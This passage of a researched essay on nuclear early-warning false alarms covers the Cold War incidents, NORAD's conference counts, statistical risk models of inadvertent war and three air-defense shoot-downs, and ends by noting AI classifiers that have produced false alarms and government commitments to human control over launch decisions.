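The two governments signed an agreement in June 2000 to build the joint center, but it never opened. A 1988 agreement on launch notification has lasted longer. It requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, though it did not cover a research rocket from Norway. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement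 is separate. Countries can also join the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement dating from 2002 whose members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance.

Crews have now launched more than 1,200 research rockets from Andøya, about twice the total by 1995. In September 2026, Isar Aerospace made the first successful orbital launch from the island. Its rocket is much larger than the one that caused the alarm, so it is at least as important now as it was in 1995 that launch notices reach the Russian radar crews.

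## How many false alarms there have been

Published documents and histories describe at least sixteen false alarms of nuclear attack that can be dated, thirteen American and three Soviet or Russian. This deliberately broad count includes two occasions when officers lost their communications or radars and suspected an attack, and one when the missiles were real but harmless.

| Date | Country | Source of the error | Highest known response |
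|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | US | Radar echoes from the Moon | NORAD and Strategic Air Command judge the alarm false |
| 24 November 1961 | US | Lost links between NORAD and Strategic Air Command | Bomber crews start engines |
| October 1962 | US | Test tape and a satellite at the Moorestown radar | Operators report an attack from Cuba |
| 23 May 1967 | US | Solar eruption that disrupted radars | Air Force begins preparing for war |
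| 13 January 1978 | USSR | Radar computer in training mode | Alarm reaches the General Staff |
| 21 June 1978 | US | Computer mistake at the PARCS radar | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 October 1979 | US | Old rocket body seen by the Mount Hebo radar | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | US | Simulated attack on live displays | Threat assessment conference; fighters and the president's airborne command post take off |
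| 5 March 1980 | US | Simulated target taken for a real one | Missile display conference |
| 6 March 1980 | US | Test data sent out as real | Missile display conference |
| 14 March 1980 | US | Real Soviet launches with an uncertain destination | Threat assessment conference; command post starts to taxi |
| 28 May 1980 | US | Fault in NORAD's message equipment | None |
| 3 June 1980 | US | The same fault | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews start engines |
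| 6 June 1980 | US | The same fault | Missile display conference; bomber crews start engines |
| 26 September 1983 | USSR | Sunlight taken for rocket plumes | Alarm probably reaches the General Staff |
| 25 January 1995 | Russia | Norwegian research rocket | Alarm probably reaches the early-warning command center; Yeltsin's part is disputed |

### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the new missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the system misclassified them as a possible missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular claim that NORAD received this warning with 99.9% certainty.

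There is little evidence for that figure. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, does not mention it in its account of the alarm. The history records that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the alarm reached "Level 5", which supposedly meant near-certainty. The percentage may have started as someone's interpretation of that level.

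The livelier versions also contain mistakes. Today I Found Out reports that the sister radars in Alaska and Britain could not confirm the missiles, but neither was operating yet. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), the recollections of a technician who worked at Thule, says the doors of NORAD's mountain headquarters were locked for hours, but NORAD did not move into the mountain until years later. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. The official history is safer to rely on, though it covers the incident in only a few sentences.

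A 99.9% reading would have meant little anyway. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study by Ray, dates Thule's initial operating capability to 1 October, four days before the alarm. That was too little time to check whether warnings at that confidence were right 999 times in 1,000. The site also lacked a tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money and only began building one that month. In 1957 the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but apparently nobody had considered the Moon.

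A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to a recent pulse will place the object much too close, which probably explains why the supposed missiles appeared to be about 3,500 km away. According to McManus, the echoes' angles and speeds did not fit the computer's model of a missile, but the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer. Engineers then made the receivers change frequency every second and a half around moonrise, so that they ignored echoes from older pulses.

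### Lost links and the Cuban crisis

On 24 November 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD. Phillips's account in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, which the blogger Alec Muffett reprints, says every link went dead at once, including commercial telephone lines on routes that were supposed to be independent. Officers thought the cause was either enemy action or a coincidence of failures. They alerted the bomber bases in the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines but had instructions not to take off. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, reproduces a New York Times report that the alert was worldwide and that aircraft rushed onto the runways. The uncertainty lasted four minutes, and General Thomas Power, who led the command, did not alert the president because he suspected a signal failure. The Times blamed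 one electronic system at NORAD. If that is right, the cause was a common-cause failure, in which one fault cut several routes at once, rather than an attack or a coincidence.

Natural events and accidents have also looked like sabotage. According to Urban Survival Site, an emergency-preparedness website, the Air Force began preparing for war on 23 May 1967 because it believed the Soviet Union had jammed its radars. Military space-weather forecasters told senior officials in time that a solar eruption was to blame. In another version of Phillips's list, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, officers mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a Soviet laser aimed at a satellite's infrared sensor.

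Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to a study of accidental war, quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD assessed warnings. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD would count an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because sabotage might have caused it. It also gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites and radars, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, when intelligence already pointed to war, a single false sensor report could therefore produce a high-confidence warning, which makes this rule a much weaker protection than dual phenomenology.

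The alarm at Moorestown, New Jersey, happened in such a crisis. In October 1962, according to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, radar operators there reported a nuclear attack under way from Cuba. The usual explanation, which Urban Survival Site repeats, is that they were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The predicted time of impact in Florida passed without an explosion. American forces spent 30 days that autumn at the second- or third-highest alert level. The National Security Archive notes that the false warnings of the missile crisis were almost unknown for many years.

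### Alarms that reached a threat assessment conference

In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski about a seven-minute threat assessment conference on the afternoon of 21 June 1978. It ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in PARCS, a radar in North Dakota. PARCS detects land-based missiles near the end of their flight, so the satellites and northern radars should have reported a real attack many minutes earlier. Odom therefore thought an attack very unlikely from the start.

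On 3 October 1979, an old rocket body set off a false alarm at a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon. NORAD's space center could catch such errors by checking whether a contact matched a known object in orbit. By the mid-1980s there were more than 4,000 known objects in orbit, according to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A rocket body about to fall to Earth is especially hard to match, since air drag keeps changing its path.

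The March 1980 alarm involved real missiles. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, puts the start of the threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March in Washington, which was 15 March in Greenwich time, the date Hart and Goldwater give. Odom counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual, but the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and the president's airborne command post began rolling as the conference opened. It closed after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without a conference but that calling one was prudent.

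Two errors earlier that month went no further than a missile display conference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both. On 5 March a computer at a new radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The same type of mistake had caused the alarm of November 1979, but on 6 March everyone concerned had received 72 hours' notice of the test and recognized the error immediately. No forces reacted. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia. William Perry, writing on the same day, blamed an operator in the United States for causing the station to receive the wrong order.

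### NORAD's own counts

Hart and Goldwater published conference totals for January 1979 to June 1980. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. Four threat assessment conferences also took place, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

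NORAD gave Marsh a longer series.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, extended the series by a year, counting 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984. The routine conferences in NORAD's table add up to 17,796, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, in line with the years before. No official counts for later years appear to be public. NORAD kept assessing warnings, so it most likely stopped releasing the numbers, though it doesn't seem to have said why.

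Many of the 20,784 events were real missile tests, and others were only changes in a sensor's settings, so writers who call them all false alarms exaggerate. The events in the smaller column, for possible threats, are closer to what most people would call false alarms, though officers usually resolved even these within minutes.

That column rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference, none of which means that the system was becoming less reliable.

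Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. The repairs at NORAD probably helped, but the threshold for calling one had also risen. By 1985, if a sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's computers displayed, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault before calling a conference. A false alarm like the one on 3 June 1980 might no longer have been included in the count of conferences.

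The counts also don't show how forces reacted. Bomber crews started their engines on 6 June 1980, apparently without a threat assessment conference. The Mount Hebo alarm did lead to a conference, but there is no report that any crew moved during that alarm.

### From four conferences to a yearly rate

Four threat assessment conferences in a year and a half is a rate of 4/1.5, or about 2.7 a year. With so few events, the true rate could be quite different. If the conferences occurred independently at a constant average rate, the number N in the period follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for its mean runs between the two values that satisfy

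$$P(N \ge 4 \mid \mu_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(N \le 4 \mid \mu_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

The solutions are 1.09 and 10.24. Dividing by 1.5 years gives an interval of about 0.7 to 6.8 conferences a year. Leaving out the Kuril alarm, because the missiles were real, gives three events, a rate of 2 a year and an interval of about 0.4 to 5.8.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the period was not a random sample. The Senate asked for the investigation in June 1980 because there had just been a run of false alarms. The full series has six conferences in seven years, or about 0.9 a year, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9.

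The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. At 2.7 a year, the chance of no conferences from 1981 through 1983 is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. At the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 1 in 9. A constant rate is therefore possible, but a change in equipment and procedures explains the gap better. The rate of 2.7 a year is best read as describing an unusually bad period with new computers, and it can't be carried over to a modern system.

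### Models of inadvertent war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of an unintended nuclear war from false alarms. Their estimates differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about what would turn an alarm into a launch.

Marsh reviewed two early models. In Bereanu's, the American and Soviet warning and launch systems form a closed loop, and a false alarm in one triggers the rest automatically. Marsh objected that, in reality, people stood between warning and launch. For the second model, Sennott and Crissey used a computer simulation and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that war followed if officers took too long to resolve one.

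Much depends on that assumption. If the 255 such conferences of 1983 lasted 3.5 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed lengths, then roughly 1.4% of them, or three or four that year, would have lasted more than 15 minutes. None led to war, so an unresolved conference can't have been enough to cause a launch in peacetime.

One of the two policies in Marsh's own model is launch on warning, under which the president might fire after a report from one kind of sensor. Marsh used a rate of one false alarm a year, based on six in six years, and concluded that the expected wait for an accidental war was at least one year. The wait would be longer if the president did not act on every such alarm.

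Under what Marsh calls launch under attack, infrared and radar must agree. Two unrelated false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch order. For land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t = \frac{27}{365 \times 24 \times 60} \approx 0.000051$$

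which gives an expected wait of 19,467 years or more. For submarine missiles the window is nine minutes and the wait 58,400 years.

These figures depend heavily on Marsh's assumptions. Because both alarms have to occur, the expected wait falls with the square of the alarm rate, so at 2.7 alarms a year instead of one, 19,467 years shrinks to about 2,700. More importantly, Marsh assumed that the two alarms were independent. If one alarm in a thousand came from a single fault that made both kinds of sensor give matching false reports, then at one alarm a year this would happen about once in 1,000 years, roughly twenty times as often as the coincidences Marsh calculated.

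Marsh also wrote that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch during any of the conferences of 1978 to 1980. That is wrong for at least two of the six. Mount Hebo itself reported a launch, and the Kuril missiles were real. Checking with the site would not have let commanders dismiss either alarm immediately.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more detailed model using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to a disaster. They give separate estimates for calm periods and crises. For crises, they treat an unresolved display conference as a more serious warning. This assumption strongly affects their crisis estimate, because a 30-day crisis would include about 21 display conferences on possible threats at the 1983 rate.

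They also had to estimate how likely a leader would be to launch after a false alarm had reached the highest level. They began with a uniform distribution, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n such alarms without a launch, the distribution and its mean are

$$f(p) = (n+1)(1-p)^n, \qquad E(p) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

They counted one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the mean for calm periods is 1/3. They had no cases for a crisis, so they kept the uniform distribution they started with, whose mean is 1/2. Both probabilities are extremely high, mostly because of that starting assumption.

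One such alarm in the 37 years their study covers, multiplied by a launch probability of 1/3, gives a risk of about 0.9% a year in calm periods. This rough calculation is much simpler than their model, but it shows how much the risk estimate depends on the Norwegian rocket. If the alarm didn't reach Yeltsin in time, as Podvig suspects, there has been no alarm at that level. The estimated frequency of such alarms would then fall, while the estimated chance of launching after one would rise to 1/2. In another version of their model, false alarms could lead to war only during a crisis.

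*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 connected scenarios, some involving false alarms, as a first step toward estimating the total probability. Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work in cryptography, argues that even estimates good to one or two orders of magnitude would be useful. That is a fair standard, but Marsh's two results differ by more than four orders of magnitude on the same alarm data. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk. The alarm counts help in estimating how often false alarms occur, but they provide very little evidence about how likely a leader would be to launch nuclear weapons in response to one.

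### What is missing from the record

Of the thirteen American alarms in the table, nine fall between June 1978 and June 1980. NORAD's computers performed badly in those years, but the period is also unusually well documented. Odom wrote notes on these conferences, sometimes on the same day, and the Carter presidential library has released many of them. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive posted Brown's memo in 2012. The Archive leaves open whether anything significant happened between the Cuban crisis and the late 1970s. For the years after 1980, it cites Blair's statement that warning failures continued without setting off alerts.

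The table may not be complete even for 1978. Odom called the PARCS conference the third of that year, while NORAD listed two for the whole year. He may have counted a call that NORAD classified differently, or NORAD's count may be wrong.

Many computer errors went unrecorded. NORAD representatives told the Senate investigators that a computer or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. If that rate had applied since 1972, when NORAD began networking its warning systems, there would have been roughly 16 to 24 such errors by June 1980. Most were probably trivial, but we can't tell from a count of conferences how many would have become serious with one more coincidence.

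The Soviet record is much less complete. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that some Russians still denied that any false alarms had occurred. Phillips assumes that the Soviet Union had as many mishaps as the United States, which is plausible given the short lives of its early satellites, but he gives no evidence for it. The gap between thirteen American alarms and three Soviet and Russian ones exists mostly because the United States has released more of its records.

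No other nuclear-armed country appears in the table. In 2015 Wright pointed out that China did not yet have a warning system and would discover bugs when it built one, as the United States and the Soviet Union had. Any false alarms China has had since then are unpublished.

### Whether the near misses were near

Popular accounts often describe these alarms as moments when nuclear war almost began. Aspects of History counts nine "near accidental launches" in which people overrode system messages that called for starting a war. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979. Forden thinks each side came close to launching twice.

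A commentator for Warrior Maven, a military news site, considers such claims "greatly exaggerated". His main evidence is Hart and Goldwater's finding that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. He also says that in almost 40 years of nuclear seminars he had met no one who knew of a conference in which a president was asked to consider using a nuclear weapon.

He is clearly right about many of the listed events. In the American cases, no one received a machine-generated instruction to start a war. The display of 28 May 1980 lasted six seconds, and the two test errors of early March did not spread beyond the command posts. Brown's memo to Carter contradicts Kimball's claim that there was a full alert. Phillips includes events from which escalation "can easily be imagined" if people had been less careful or an unlucky coincidence had occurred. Almost any mishap with a nuclear force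 would meet that test.

Barrett and colleagues knew of no missile attack conference in the 37 years up to their study, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08 a year, or about one every twelve years. The record also mostly reflects calm periods, when most of the known alarms occurred. The alarms of 1961 and 1962 are less famous and less well documented than those of 1980, but they deserve more concern because officers faced them when a real attack seemed possible.

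Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that war had been close, but the response on 3 June troubled them. After the command posts had decided that their data was false, there was still "an air of confusion" while people searched for the cause. The senators asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a burst of erroneous data.

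## Three shoot-downs in which human checks failed

In every known false alarm of nuclear attack, people held their fire. Air-defense crews face a similar task with much less time, and some have shot down civilian or allied aircraft. Investigators have examined three such cases in some detail.

| Case | What the equipment reported | What the crew believed | How the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
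| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing steadily | An Iranian fighter was diving toward the ship | An officer did not look at the altitude reading in front of him |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Two enemy missiles, which were really allied aircraft | Missiles were attacking | Identification signals worked poorly, and crews had learned to trust the software |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction, by 107° | An American missile was approaching | The operator did not get through to his superiors and fired without authorization |

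### Correct readings on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The Bandar Abbas airport was also a military base, and Iran had flown F-14 fighters from it that week. The airliner took off late, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats.

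Rear Admiral Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the final minutes from the data tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control. Two of Fogarty's superiors added their own reviews: General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

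The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and this one answered in Mode III, which airliners use. But an operator had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. The operator's console once showed a Mode II code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14. The code never appeared again, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the crew kept the label.

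The second mistake concerned altitude. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who passed on information about air tracks began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending and speeding up. It was actually climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats could have seen this on his own console, but he relayed the report without looking. The adviser told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

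The adviser trusted his colleagues over an accurate machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Three other members of the watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the ship's communication circuit, their agreement added no evidence, just as the four matching displays at the American command posts added none in November 1979.

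Investigators never fully explained the false reports of a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story reject information that doesn't fit it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation for at least one report. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had already merged the airliner's track with one from another ship and given it that ship's track number, 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending.

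The two explanations are compatible, since a true report about the wrong aircraft would have reinforced what the crew already believed. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data was accurate. He was right about the radar, but reusing a track number during an engagement makes a dangerous mix-up easy.

The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before the decision, and Crist estimated that he effectively had less than a minute. During that time Rogers was also directing the surface battle, with one of the ship's two guns out of action. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, so he depended on spoken reports. He had also moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him and given that officer's old post to someone less experienced,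 which Crist thought removed a double check.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the frigate USS Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing and wasn't giving off an F-14's radar emissions, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have changed the outcome. Crowe thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had ignored repeated warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist is more convincing, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles when he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter. A report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again.

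The crew's version also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first described an aircraft diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 mph. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 mph.

### Rare errors among millions of Patriot observations

Better use of the machine's data might have prevented the mistake on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite problem. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

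The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. In that war, the Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The system classified one of the two allied aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Keeping the Patriots out of air defense therefore did not protect the aircrews, because a battery could fire at targets in either category.

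The panel's figures make this one of the best-documented examples of a base-rate problem in combat. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriots were defending, a ratio the panel rounded to 4,000 to 1. Because about 60 Patriot fire units were in the region, the panel estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft "were in the millions", enough to make even very improbable errors likely.

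Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 units gives 2.46 million possible observations. If each had an independent probability p of leading to a mistaken shot, the probability of at least one such shot in n observations would be

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

With p at one in a million, the risk is about 91%. Keeping it below 5% would require an error rate of about one in 48 million. Both results are rough, because no battery could have seen every flight, so the true number of observations was smaller, and because the errors were not independent. An aircraft with a broken transponder would not answer any battery it passed.

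The batteries engaged all nine missiles and wrongly shot down two aircraft, so nine of these eleven targets, or 82%, were genuine. If each sortie counts as one object, the odds that an object was an enemy missile were 9 to 41,000 before classification and 9 to 2 afterwards. The likelihood ratio was about 20,500, far better than that of most medical tests. If Iraq had fired one missile instead of nine, the same error rate would have made two of every three targets friendly.

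These figures describe the software and the crews together, because they count only the cases in which a battery fired. The panel did not publish how often somebody stopped an engagement after the software misclassified an aircraft. If that happened often, the software alone was less accurate than the likelihood ratio suggests.

Three checks could have caught the mistakes:

- Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves through Mode IV, an encrypted military transponder signal. It "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
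- Other radars could have supplied a second view, such as those on the AWACS warning aircraft and Aegis ships. But the links between systems were too weak for crews to match and share tracks reliably. A battery could be "very much alone", and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.
- The operators could have overruled the software. But the system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained them to trust it.

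That training suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for, when a crew would have no time to question each target. It was poorly suited to a month with nine missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The panel did not claim to know exactly why each shot happened, because the events were complex and it often lacked the data.

In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had first mistakenly tracked the aircraft. That error apparently led the pilot to misidentify the battery.

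The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification signals and links between systems. The Vincennes case suggests that more oversight and control would not be enough alone, because Rogers and his officers controlled every step and still shot down an airliner. An operator with time to intervene but no separate source of information could do little except guess whether the classification was right.

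### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

An Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq that night and was expecting American retaliation. It denied responsibility for several days, then admitted that its forces had mistaken the airliner for a US missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

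The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) is the main source for what happened inside the unit. According to a summary of it by Janes, a publisher of defense information, the weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range missile launcher with its own radar on a tracked vehicle. Its crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107°. The crew believed the airliner was approaching from 52°, roughly northeast.

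The radar had detected a real aircraft, but an alignment error made every bearing wrong by the same amount, so the crew could not have found the error by comparing one target with another. They needed an outside reference, such as a known landmark, another radar or a conversation with headquarters.

That conversation did not take place in time, and the operator fired without authorization. World of Aviation reports that the Iranian investigators blamed both the misalignment and poor communication between the operator and his superiors. The rule requiring permission was meant for such cases, but it worked only if the operator held fire when nobody answered.

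The military already had some of the missing information. Iran had raised its air-defense alert at about 4 a.m. and put the armed forces in charge of approving departures. They cleared Flight 752 at 6:10 a.m., shortly before takeoff. Either the operator never received word that an airliner was about to leave, or he received it and fired anyway.

The misalignment also does not fully explain the misidentification. A 107° error in a radar's bearings changes a target's apparent direction but not its height or speed. An airliner climbing away from an airport should still have looked different from an incoming missile, just as Flight 655 looked different from a diving F-14. To explain the mistake, we would need to know what else the operator saw and what he did to identify the target.

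*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, notes that Iran gave no information about which steps the operator took to tell an airliner from a threat, and that it treated his commanders' actions as outside the scope of its final report. Missile experts told the team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight from hitting the aircraft by ending its radar guidance, but he would have had only seconds to change his mind.

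Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, and its prime minister said the team had found Iran's official account "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial". Canada was hardly neutral, but its criticism is reasonable because the account of the misalignment comes from the state whose forces fired, and outsiders have nothing like the Vincennes tapes to check it against. Misalignment and poor communication probably contributed, but why the operator thought the target was a missile remains uncertain.

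### Misidentification in the 2026 Iran war

At least two more cases have occurred in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, but officials have not explained how the mistakes happened. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed no cause.

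Early press accounts assumed that ground-based missiles had shot down the three F-15Es. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If so, the central mistake may have been a pilot's, and it would be wrong to use the incident as evidence about automated air defense.

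On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the full investigation was still under way and that the Pentagon had just adopted "incorrect targeting" to replace the term "friendly fire".

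The Navy has finished investigating an earlier case, the December 2024 shoot-down of a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea by the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that investigators cited insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the ships. At least the last two problems resemble those of 1988, when an officer passed on a report without checking it and the crew of the Sides did not voice their doubts.

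### Air defense and strategic warning

Air-defense crews usually have much less time than officers watching for a nuclear attack. Flight 655 was flying five to six miles a minute, so when it was nine miles from the Vincennes, it could have been overhead in about a minute and a half. A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. In November 1979, some officers doubted the alarm within a minute and could still spend several more minutes confirming it was false without losing the chance to respond.

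They also worked in several command posts that could check one another, whereas in each of the three shoot-downs a single crew decided with little or no outside help.

Real attacks are also far more common in air defense than in nuclear early warning. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes arrived in the Gulf, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then made it clearer to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. A captain cannot assume that every alarm is false. Officers watching for a nuclear missile attack would have been right every time so far if they had assumed this, although it would make the warning system useless in a real attack.

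For these reasons, the shoot-downs cannot be used to estimate how often a nuclear false alarm would lead to a launch. They are more relevant to a crisis, when officers have stronger reasons to expect an attack and a missile from a nearby submarine might leave only a few minutes to decide.

Air defense crews also have much more power to fire on their own than nuclear missile crews do. Rogers could order an engagement himself, and the Tor-M1 operator could evidently launch without permission. Soviet missile crews in 1983 could not have launched in peacetime without a preliminary command from the country's leaders.

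## AI systems already used to flag nuclear threats

AI already flags some kinds of nuclear threat. One company runs a classifier that looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons, and US intelligence analysts use general-purpose chatbots. The classifier and the chatbots have both produced false alarms. As of late 2026, no government appears to have announced that it uses a detector that learned its rules from training data to decide whether a nuclear missile attack is under way.

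### What governments have said about missile warning

Most public promises concern the decision to launch. In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is nonbinding, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. It also doesn't cover warning. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

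In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States used broader wording, promising human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. A missile warning clearly informs such a decision. But the paper did not mention AI, and a similar promise in the State Department's draft declaration on military AI was left out of the final version.

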